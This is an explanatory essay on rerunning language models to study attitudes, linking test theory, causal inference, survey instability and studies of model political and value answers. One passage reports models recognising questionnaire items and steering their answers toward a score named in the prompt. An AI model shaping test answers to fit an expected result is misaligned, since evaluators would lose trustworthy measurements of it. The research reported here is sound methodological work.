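# Repeated sampling and counterfactual reruns of language models in research on attitudes and behavior

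## What rerunning a model makes possible that human studies cannot do

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. Repeated sampling means giving a model the same text many times and recording how its answers vary. A counterfactual rerun means starting the model again from the same point with one thing changed. Psychologists would like to do both with people, especially when studying attitudes (favorable or unfavorable evaluations of something), but they cannot because people remember the questions they have already answered.

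In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined a way around this. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, "washes his brains", and asks him again. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so he is sometimes for and sometimes against. After many rounds the interviewer calculates the share of favorable answers. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick borrowed the story for their 1968 textbook on the statistics of mental tests, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, call the story extremely useful to the test theory that followed.

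### Why test theory needed a brainwashing

Test theory took its idea of error from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different readings. If the disturbances are accidental, they tend to cancel, so the average reading is a good estimate of the planet's position. In 1888, Francis Edgeworth proposed treating test scores the same way. But people remember their last answer, learn from the test and get tired of it, so one person's repeated answers are not independent, unlike the astronomer's readings. Lord and Novick needed independent repetitions to define their central quantity, so they imagined repetitions that nobody could carry out.

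That quantity is the true score. For one person and one question it is t = E(X), where X is the observed answer and E is the average over an endless series of repetitions with a brainwashing after each. The error in any single answer is X − t. If we code a favorable answer as 1 and an unfavorable one as 0, Mr. Brown's true score is his probability of answering favorably. If that probability is 0.7, each of his answers has an error of either +0.3 or −0.7, and these errors average to zero over the repetitions.

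Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* points out that the astronomers assumed that errors cancel and could have been wrong, while Lord and Novick defined the true score so that errors cancel whatever Mr. Brown, their hypothetical respondent, does. Borsboom's larger complaint is that for people the repetitions are imaginary, and hard even to imagine properly. A true score belongs to a person at one moment, so washing Mr. Brown's brain between repetitions must restore him "with respect to time itself" and not just clear his memory. It is also unclear what would make his answers differ. If nothing varies between repetitions, Mr. Brown must contain some mysterious randomness of his own. If everything may vary, the series includes him answering under water or after turning into somebody else. If only some things vary, the theorist has decided in advance which influences count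 as error, which makes the definition circular. Borsboom concludes that the true score is best thought of as a fiction.

### Attitudes, acts and the missing comparison

Attitude research uses a person's answers to determine their position on an issue. According to *Opinion-Attitude Methodology*, researchers usually take the response as it stands, have an interviewer or analyst rate it, or use a scoring rule to combine several responses into a position on a scale. People mostly care about this position because they expect it to predict what the person will do, but it often predicts this poorly. In a study published in 1934, Richard LaPiere reported traveling around the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s. Only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in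 ten of the owners who replied said no. Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies of attitudes and behavior in 1969 and found correlations that were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero.

Part of the gap arises because the question didn't match the situation. The letter was about Chinese guests in general, while the clerk faced two particular people with luggage, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. Money, manners and the wish to avoid a scene also affect how a clerk acts. Asking may also change behavior, since an owner who has just put a refusal in writing might treat the next guests differently because of it.

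To find out whether writing the letter changes how the owner receives guests, one would want to watch the same owner receive the same guests on the same evening, once after writing the letter and once without having written it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes this comparison in general terms. A unit u (here the owner) has two potential outcomes, Yₜ(u) under a treatment t (the letter) and Y꜀(u) under a control condition c (no letter). The causal effect of the letter on this owner is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

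Experiments on people compare groups, because the same person can't be observed both with and without the treatment. The researcher randomly assigns many owners to write the letter or not, then compares the two groups' averages. The difference estimates the average effect over the population, which is enough for many purposes. But Holland warns that if effects differ a lot between individuals, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest. If writing the letter made half the owners more welcoming and the other half equally less so, the average effect would be zero.

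Another solution works for light switches. If people flick a switch up and look at the lamp, then flick it down and look again, most will accept that they have seen both potential outcomes of one unit. Holland identifies two assumptions behind this conclusion. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when one tries the switch. Causal transience means that the earlier trial left nothing behind that could affect the later one. Human subjects meet neither assumption, and the purpose of brainwashing Mr. Brown was to ensure causal transience.

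### How a language model produces an answer

A language model's behavior depends on its weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is all the text the model has available when it produces the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model generates text one token at a time. A neural network uses the context to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the context and repeats the process until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

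Temperature controls how random this choice is. The network gives each token v a score s(v), and the token's probability is proportional to exp(s(v)/T), where T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at a temperature close to zero the model almost always picks the most likely token. Suppose the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and the probabilities are 70% and 30% at temperature 1. With the same weights and question, the model answers "yes" 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2.

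Chatzi and colleagues call such models stateless, meaning that they keep no memory between runs. Unless a developer adds a memory feature, a model retains a conversation only in its context. Lazarsfeld had to imagine brainwashing a person between repetitions, but a researcher can reset a model by deleting the context. Causal transience therefore holds by design. Temporal stability also holds as long as nobody alters the weights or the surrounding software, though in practice someone sometimes does. Borsboom asked what varies between repetitions, and for a model it is the random draws, whose exact distribution the researcher can know. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researcher also set the amount of "error" by choosing the temperature.

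Rerunning a model with a cleared context removes its record of earlier answers but leaves its weights unchanged. The weights retain what the model learned in training, including published questionnaires, so it could still recognize a test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models matched questionnaire items to the traits they measure with an average F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 0.94 out of 1. When the prompt named a target score, the more advanced models chose answers that came within about 0.1 to 0.2 of it on average.

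### Three kinds of rerun

The obstacles in human research differ, and different reruns remove them.

| Kind of rerun | What stays the same | What changes | Human obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rerun | Model and context | The random draws | Memory, learning and fatigue from earlier askings |
| Edited rerun | Model and context, apart from the edit | One part of the context or of the model's internal state, which the researcher changes on purpose; the random draws | Nobody can see one person under two conditions from the same starting point |
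| Same-noise rerun | As in an edited rerun, and also the random draws | Only the edited part and what follows from it | Chance differences between the two answers under comparison |

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate all three kinds of rerun with an invented exchange about a favorite color. In the original run, the model's answer is that its favorite color is blue and that blue is the color of the sea. A fresh rerun starts right after the word "blue" with new draws. The answer then continues with thanks for the question and a remark about whether the user likes blue too, so it differs from the original even though nobody has changed a word. When "blue" is replaced with "purple", again with new draws, the answer continues with thanks and a question about the user's favorite. One pair of answers cannot show how much of this difference is due to "purple", because the draws differ as well. Only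 when the sampler also repeats its original draws does the edited answer parallel the first, with purple as the favorite color and the color of lavender.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) relates the difference between edited reruns and same-noise reruns to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. An edited rerun is an intervention, because it changes something and produces new outcomes to observe. A same-noise rerun is a counterfactual, because it shows how an outcome that already happened would have turned out had something been different. In Holland's terms, the kind of rerun needed depends on the unit. If the unit is the model in a given context, its "response" is a whole set of probabilities, and edited reruns measure that set under both conditions. If the unit is a single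 run with its particular random noise, only a same-noise rerun supplies the missing potential outcome.

To repeat the same random draws in a rerun, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws, is not enough in the color example, because the rerun begins in the middle of the answer and the draws no longer line up with the words. Their sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gives it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing. It records the random numbers, changes the target score in the prompt, and reuses the numbers to get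 a similar text of a different quality. Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from a text whose random numbers were not recorded, by drawing numbers that would have produced it.

The result of a counterfactual rerun depends on how the sampler uses its random noise. Suppose the possible answers are "no opinion", "favorable" and "unfavorable", with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. A simple sampler might lay these end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a single number. If it draws 0.69, the answer is "favorable". If an edit to the prompt then changes the probabilities to 0, 0.65 and 0.35, the same number gives "unfavorable", even though the edit made a favorable answer more likely. A Gumbel sampler rules this out because it keeps the original token unless some other token has become more likely relative to it, a property that Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability. Yet both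 samplers produce the same percentages over many runs, so researchers cannot tell from any amount of ordinary output which counterfactual is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel choice by pointing to its long use in models of human decisions, and acknowledge that this is an appeal to precedent.

Stability also has a drawback. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such reruns always raise the probability of the token that the sampler originally drew, regardless of what the token means after the edit. If the answer options are labeled A and B, and the edit swaps which letter means "favorable", the replayed noise still makes the original letter more likely.

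These problems do not affect averages. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharing noise changes how runs pair up but not the percentages within each condition. In the paper's comparisons of models on test questions, shared noise led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The same arithmetic applies to comparing a question before and after an edit. If the chance of a favorable answer is 70% before the edit and 60% after it, 100 pairs of independent runs give a 95% margin of about 13 points either side of the 10-point drop, so the study could easily miss it. With a Gumbel sampler, shared noise and one-token answers, the answer within a pair can change only from favorable to unfavorable, and the margin shrinks to about 6 points. The gain is probably smaller for longer answers, because the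 shared draws act on increasingly different texts as the two answers diverge.

An edit may still change more than the researcher intended. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the internal states and weights of models such as GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and compared continuations generated with the same noise. Edits that targeted gender also altered continuations unrelated to gender. Such a side effect is a confound, a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Rewording a prompt can also introduce confounds, and replaying the noise does not remove them.

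### Seventy favorable answers in a hundred

Lazarsfeld imagined asking a Mr. Brown the same question many times, erasing his memory after each answer. Researchers can carry out this procedure exactly with a language model by starting each run with an empty context and keeping the wording and temperature the same. If 70 of 100 runs give a favorable answer, the best estimate of the probability of a favorable answer is 0.70. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 0.046, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 79%. Four hundred runs would halve the interval's width. The runs estimate the response distribution, which is the set of probabilities of the model's possible answers to one fixed context. Variation between runs is sampling noise, since only the random draws differ. The 0.70 is therefore an estimate of a true score, the expected result over repeated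 askings, based on repetitions that actually took place.

For a model, "attitude" can only mean a stable pattern in its evaluative answers, with no claim that it feels anything, and 100 runs of one wording do not establish such a pattern. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) argues that, for models that grade other models' work, agreement across repeated samples of one prompt measures sampling noise, and only varied phrasings can show whether the verdict depends on the wording. The interval of 61% to 79% would be just as narrow if a small change of phrasing moved the figure to 30%. The figure also depends on the temperature. By the arithmetic above, a model that gives 70% at temperature 1 would give about 84% at 0.5, and neither figure better represents the model's real opinion.

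Answering favorably in 70% of runs does not indicate how warm a respondent's attitude is. A respondent who is mildly in favor of the United Nations, and sure of it, answers favorably every time and scores 100%. Borsboom gives a medical example of this mistake. If a diagnostic test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.80 on that test, but he does not have 80% of the disease. A true score describes how a respondent tends to answer a particular question, and it exists even when the question is senseless. Whether it reflects something worth calling an attitude is a question of validity, which more runs do not help answer.

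In a human survey, 70 favorable answers out of 100 might come from 70 firm supporters and 30 firm opponents, or from 100 people who all waver like Mr. Brown. When a model is rerun 100 times, all the answers come from one respondent, so a 70–30 split means that the respondent literally wavers. But a model learns from text by many people who disagree, and the split could reflect a mixture of their views as easily as anything like Mr. Brown's uncertainty. Rerunning the same question cannot distinguish the two. The interval treats each run as the unit of analysis (the thing that counts as one independent case), so it is based on 100 cases. The same runs provide only one case for a claim about models in general, and none for a claim about people.

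## Asking the same opinion question many times

People often change their answers when asked the same opinion question in a later interview. Political scientists have debated why since the 1960s, because the explanation bears on whether polls measure opinions at all.

### Three explanations of a changed answer

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel survey in which interviewers returned to the same Americans about every two years. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. A person's first answer predicted the third as well as the second answer did. If opinions had been changing gradually, the second answer should have been the better predictor because it was more recent. Converse concluded in 1964 that the public is a mixture of people with firm opinions and people with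 none, who answer almost at random. This explanation best fit a question about the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power, on which he estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that people answer the same question inconsistently mainly because the question is vague. Someone with a settled view of public housing still has to work out what a vague question means and which of several vague answers comes closest to that view, and may do so differently the next time. Achen modeled this vagueness, estimated its size, and applied the estimates to the main earlier study. He found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the vagueness of the questions rather than from the respondents.

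In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) criticized both explanations. Converse treated any change of answer as a sign that the person had no attitude, which they thought too extreme for most issues. The rival account typically attributed half or more of the variance in answers to "measurement error", but nobody had explained what that error consisted of. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people hold considerations (reasons for favoring one side) on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people average whichever considerations are on their minds, and these are more likely to include things they have thought about recently.

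In a 1987 survey discussed by Zaller and Feldman, a teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman argue that such a person can give two strongly felt, contradictory answers without any change in the underlying mix of considerations. Interviewers also recorded what respondents had in mind. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of respondents showed some ambivalence when they explained an answer they had just given. Among those who had to talk through the issue before answering, about three quarters showed some ambivalence.

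The theory also explains why earlier questions change later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The share was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

### Why a few interviews cannot settle it

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents switched answers on a repeated two-option question. Suppose opinion is evenly divided and 23% of people switch between any two interviews. Two very different publics could produce this figure. In the first, which follows Converse, 46% of people flip a coin each time and the other 54% never change their answer. In the second, which is closer to Achen, everyone has a firm opinion, but each answer has a 13% chance of misreporting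 it.

| Interviews | Same answer every time, if 46% flip coins | Same answer every time, if everyone errs 13% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 56.6% |

The third interview doesn't help tell the two publics apart. Three yes-or-no answers either all agree or split two to one, and a split always contains two disagreeing pairs, so the share of people with split answers can be calculated from the share who switch between two interviews. Converse's observation about the first and third answers doesn't help either, because both publics would produce it. The two publics differ by three percentage points at the fourth interview, but by then some respondents have dropped out and others have really changed their minds. Zaller and Feldman's account is even harder to separate from Achen's. If each person answers from a single consideration, drawn from a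 pool in which 87% point the same way, the percentages match the right-hand column for any number of interviews, so Zaller and Feldman needed the respondents' own remarks to support their theory.

The time between interviews also causes problems. Jenke and King point out that a long gap gives people time to forget the question, but also time to learn something that changes their answer. After a short gap, their answer is less likely to have changed, but they are more likely to remember the question. Jenke and King therefore asked the same question twice within one survey, with similar questions in between. The question was usually a choice between two described candidates or policies. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned the repetition. Some may have remembered the question without saying so, but Jenke and King also report other tests that suggest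 respondents forgot it.

Jenke and King's experiments count against both of the older explanations, and to some extent against Zaller and Feldman's. Four improvements to the wording of questions in a national election survey made no significant difference to how often people switched answers. Placing the same question before the repeated one each time, which should have brought the same considerations to mind, made almost no difference either. Jenke and King conclude that much of the switching comes from randomness in people themselves. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then had them vote in four races. The best policy was to choose A every time, but 45% of respondents departed from it. This could reflect randomness or deliberate hedging by people who didn't want to put all their votes on one side.

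### Splitting chance from wording

An interviewer could easily tell the two publics in the table apart by asking each person the question 100 times, if people forgot each asking before the next. Those who answer by coin flip would give each answer about 50 times, while those with a firm side would choose it about 87 times. Fresh reruns of a language model give this kind of count, but only for one wording at a time.

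Researchers can separate chance from the effect of wording with the law of total variance. Let X be the answer, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let W be a wording picked at random from a list. Then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | W)] + Var(E[X | W]).

The first term on the right is the variance between reruns of the same wording, averaged over the wordings, and it measures sampling noise. The second is the variance of the average answer across wordings, and it measures how much the phrasing affects the answers.

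Two hypothetical models each answer ten wordings of one question many times. Model A says yes 70% of the time under each wording. Model B always says yes under seven wordings and always says no under the other three. Both say yes 70% of the time overall, and their answers have the same total variance, 0.21. For model A, all of this variance is within wordings (0.7 × 0.3), because its rate of yes answers is the same under each one. For model B, all of it is between wordings (0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)²), because its answer never changes within a wording. Only model A's answers vary by chance, like those of Lazarsfeld's Mr. Brown, while model B's are entirely predictable once we know the wording.

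The totals had to match, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the percentage of yeses. Anyone who pools the answers without their wording labels therefore cannot tell the models apart, however many answers there are. Asking each wording once helps little, because model B gives exactly seven yeses, which is also model A's most common total. Asking each wording twice is usually enough, because model B gives the same answer both times on all ten wordings, while model A does so only about 0.4% of the time.

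Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. Model A would then always answer yes, its most likely answer under all ten wordings, and would look like a firm supporter. Zero temperature also distorts wording effects. A rephrasing that lowers the chance of yes from 51% to 49% reverses the answer, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% leaves the answer unchanged.

### Political and value questions under many prompts

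The wordings can differ in anything that ought to be irrelevant to the answer, such as the order of the options or the language of the question. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied such features in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each condition they drew 300 prompt configurations, which varied the instructions, the labels and order of the answer options, and the language, among other things. They spread the configurations evenly over the alternatives, so each of the 14 languages came up about 21 times.

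Debevc and colleagues didn't need to rerun the models, because the models' weights are public. They read the probability of each of the four answer options directly, which gives the response distribution without sampling noise. But the method rescales the four probabilities to add up to one and ignores everything else the model might have written. A model that would refuse to answer nine times out of ten is therefore scored only on the remaining tenth.

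On average, most of the models came out left and libertarian, as in earlier studies, but the instructions, language and answer format moved the coordinates substantially. Debevc and colleagues interpret the differences between languages as measurement drift rather than as evidence that the models reason from a distinct culture in each language. Variance calculated from the models' answer probabilities was higher on the economic axis than on the social one, partly because the economic score depends on fewer propositions with heavier weights. The researchers calculate that a respondent who answers at random has a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. The economic variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points, so a respondent with no opinions could easily land two points left or right of center in a single sitting.

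Reversing the option order revealed when a model answers without regard to the propositions, which fresh reruns could not. A model that always picks the first option gives the same answers in every rerun, so it would look like a respondent with firm opinions. Under the standard order, it scores 4.36 points toward authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues averaged over reversed labels and reversed option order, which brings such a model back to zero on both axes. In every condition, the smallest of the eight models scored exactly what this design produces for a respondent that ignores the content. Converse inferred that an opinion was missing when answers changed, but a model can lack an opinion and still answer with perfect consistency.

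Letting a model write out its thoughts before choosing an option also shifted its position. That comparison covered only English, with 12 closely matched pairs of prompts per model, so it is better evidence that the procedure affects the answer than of the size of the effect.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. They ran one prompt ten times per model and question, then tried 30 versions that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. They added the standard deviation across reruns to the standard deviation across versions and divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%), which means that the noise in one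 model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units on a map of national cultures, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries.

The 42% probably overstates the problem somewhat, because Nguyen and Ahmad add standard deviations together, which they chose deliberately as an upper bound. Independent sources of noise combine through their variances, so standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 give a total of 0.5, rather than the 0.7 produced by simple addition. The study also separates chance from wording imperfectly. According to the paper, GPT-4o answered at its default temperature throughout. If it answered each of the 30 versions only once, the spread of its answers includes sampling noise as well as wording effects, and GPT-4o was one of the less reliable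 models in the study. The open models answered the 30 versions at temperature zero, with the distortions described above.

Some of the instability is mild. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer under 25 of 29 alternative versions. Any different number counts as a departure, and the standard deviation was 1.23 points, so many of the changes must have been small.

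*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that when models stand in for survey respondents, their answers shift systematically between equivalent prompts. It proposes a statistical test that should remain valid whichever prompt the researcher picks. Without such a test, a company comparing two advertisements on simulated customers might find a difference that disappears when it rephrases the instructions.

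### When every run gives the same answer

Some questions produce hardly any sampling noise. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, repeated 14 psychology studies with a version of GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times at temperature 1. They had expected the runs to differ as people do. In six of the studies, the answers to a central question were nearly identical, which made the planned analysis impossible. People disagree on these questions, which included moral dilemmas and a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as though they had a right answer.

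Most of these uniform answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed, but the answer about political identity did not. GPT-3.5 answered "conservative" in 99.6% of runs, and when Park and colleagues reversed the options it answered "liberal" in 99.3%. This is a real example of model B. If we code "conservative" as 1 and every other answer as 0, and weight the two orders equally, the order of the options accounts for about 98% of the variance. A thousand runs using only one order would have made the model's political identity look stable.

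Nguyen and Ahmad found the same kind of uniformity in some models newer than GPT-3.5. On the question about homosexuality, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini always gave the highest possible score. GPT-4o-mini had a noise ratio of zero on at least six of the ten questions, meaning that neither rerunning nor rephrasing them changed its answers. But the effect is far from universal, and Yi-6B had a ratio above 1 on nine of the ten questions.

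Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model in the study, also showed no variation between reruns, but this was inevitable because Nguyen and Ahmad had run it with settings that removed the randomness. They tested no newer models, so their results don't show whether the frontier models of late 2026 vary between reruns.

Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out of their averages because counting a refusal as zero variation would have made the model look perfectly reliable on questions it didn't answer.

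### Whose answers the runs sample

When a model's answers do vary, it's unclear whether they belong to one respondent. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, raises this doubt using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. An honest human player would have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot's context contains only answers that narrow the possibilities, with no record of a choice. The paper suggests that a model similarly keeps a range of possible characters open, which the text it generates gradually narrows.

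On this view, 70 favorable answers in 100 might come from many characters, 70 of whom were in favor. Asking a second question in the same conversation gives some evidence. Suppose that a model favors the United Nations in 70% of runs and foreign aid in 70%. If the answers are independent, it favors both in 49% of runs. If 70% of runs produce an internationalist and the rest a nationalist, it favors both in 70%. But the higher figure wouldn't show that the character was there from the beginning, because the model produces its second answer with the first in its context and may just be staying consistent with it. The outputs alone can show whether the two answers are correlated, but not which explanation is right.

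GPT-3.5's answers within a run were not always politically consistent. Park and colleagues asked the model about its political identity, then gave it a questionnaire about moral values, on which liberals and conservatives typically differ. The model gave right-leaning moral answers both in runs where it had called itself conservative and in runs where it had called itself liberal. If it had answered the first question as a liberal character, it did not keep that character for the questionnaire.

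*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each conversation as comparable to one respondent in a survey, drawing on earlier proposals that a language model resembles a collection of agents or a library. Unlike a human population, however, this collection depends partly on the researcher's settings. The study samples at a temperature of 0.7 and draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covers 90% of the probability. If a model's next word would be "yes" with probability 92% and "no" with 8%, this procedure never produces a "no".

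A good reply to the argument from characters is that the model produces them in certain proportions, however many there are. If a model answers favorably 70% of the time, does so again next week and differs in this from other models, then the 70% is a fact about that model under those conditions. Human attitudes may be no more unified. Zaller and Feldman's teacher had no single position on public spending, but the mix of considerations behind the two answers was the teacher's own and may not have changed. In one of Jenke and King's models, a person with a fixed 70% belief that an option is better chooses it 70% of the time, so a constant belief produces varying answers.

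Experiments can partly separate the model's influence on a distribution of answers from the prompt's. Debevc and colleagues also gave their models political roles to play, and the larger models moved to clearly different regions of the compass, so their usual left-libertarian position is only one of several that the same weights can produce. But when the role was left-wing and authoritarian, most of the models failed to move in the authoritarian direction. If the prompt alone decided the answers, this role should have been no harder than the others, so the failure points to a limit in the models themselves.

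The reply is also stronger for some distributions than for others. Model A's 70% holds under all ten wordings, so it can reasonably be called an attitude, in the limited sense that applies to models. Model B's 70% depends on which wordings were chosen. The same model would have scored 50% on a list with five "yes" wordings and five "no" wordings. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) treats a model's values as reliable only if they hold when the questions are reworded, and adds that using more prompts does not address whether an answer rests on anything like an inner belief.

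## Measuring confidence before a choice without leaving a memory of it

Someone who hesitates between two jobs and then takes one often likes that job more afterward than before. Perhaps making the choice changed their opinion, or perhaps they slightly preferred that job all along and the choice revealed it. To tell which, a researcher would need to ask how much the person liked each job just before choosing, without the question leaving a memory or affecting the choice.

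### Brehm's experiment and its flaw

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about the same, and then rate the items again. People tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and calculate it as the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's. Brehm's procedure became a standard test of Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, as did experiments in which people write essays against their own views. Festinger's theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when their choices conflict with their preferences, and reduce the discomfort by changing the preferences. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change without discomfort, by proposing that people work out what they like partly by noticing what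 they have chosen.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain an objection that Chen and Risen published in 2010. Ratings are noisy, so a person rarely likes two items equally even if she rates them the same, and her choice reveals a difference that the ratings didn't capture. Suppose a woman rates a blender and a coffee maker 5 out of 10 each, but her true scores are 5.5 for the blender and 4.5 for the coffee maker. She will usually choose the blender. When she rates both again, her expected ratings are 5.5 and 4.5, which gives a spread of (5.5 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = 1 point, although she hasn't changed her mind. If she chooses the blender only 80% of the time, the expected spread is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points.

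Testing more people doesn't remove this artifact. The researcher labels items "chosen" or "rejected" after seeing the choices, so most of the items that people liked more to begin with end up in the "chosen" group. The artifact disappears only if people's choices are unrelated to their preferences.

Izuma and Murayama also simulated the experiment 10,000 times, each time with 80 items and ten participants whose preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items moved clearly apart after choices between equally rated items, but hardly at all after choices between a liked and a disliked item. Dissonance theory predicts the same contrast, because an easy choice should cause little discomfort. In the simulation, the contrast arose because the first ratings had already shown which item was better when the choice was easy, so the choice added little information. The contrast had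 been one of the theory's successes, but noisy ratings would produce it even if preferences stayed the same.

### What is left after the correction

Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice and only then chooses. A choice cannot affect ratings that came before it, so any spread in this group is an artifact, and researchers can subtract it from the spread in the usual order (rate, choose, rate). They found a spread in the control group, and in their first study the usual order produced no reliable effect beyond it. After they made the choice more important to participants, the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

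Another solution is to make the choice random without telling the participant. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two vacation destinations would flash on a screen for two milliseconds and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed nonsense strings, so the picks could not reflect their preferences. People still raised their ratings of the destinations they believed they had picked, but not when a computer made the choice.

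Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of free-choice experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a later meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, covers only designs free of the artifact and concludes that choosing does change preferences. However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment that found no support for an effect of merely choosing, at least in decisions under risk. The human effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than psychologists believed for fifty years, and it may not extend to every kind of choice.

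It is also unclear whether people need to remember a choice for it to change their preferences. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues ran the free-choice experiment with amnesic patients, and psychologists took the spread in the patients' ratings as a sign that preferences can change without any conscious memory of choosing. But the ratings of Chen and Risen's control group also spread, and those participants had not yet made a choice. As Izuma and Murayama point out, the patients' results could therefore be due entirely to the artifact. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues returned to the question after the critique in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (2014), and the same group made a stronger claim in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017). Episodic memory is memory for particular past events, such as having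 picked the blender. If the group is right, choosing changes a preference only when the person remembers the choice.

People remember a choice after making it, and lose that memory only through ordinary forgetting or brain damage. A language model's only record of its choice is the text in its context, which a researcher can leave in or take out.

### Thirty-six versions of the same question

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how models change their answers. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model with public weights. In the first turn, the model chose between two numbers for a city's latitude, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It got about three quarters of these questions right.

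Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence from the scores that the network gave to the tokens "a" and "b" immediately after the words "My answer is:", instead of asking the model how confident it was. They turned the scores into probabilities as a sampler does, but with a constant τ in place of the temperature, because the network's raw probabilities are too extreme. They set τ to 3.3, the value that made confidence match accuracy most closely on 40,000 other questions. If the two scores differ by 3.3, the raw probability of the higher option is 96% and the corrected confidence is 73%. Reading the scores adds nothing to the context, so the second turn can start without any record of the measurement.

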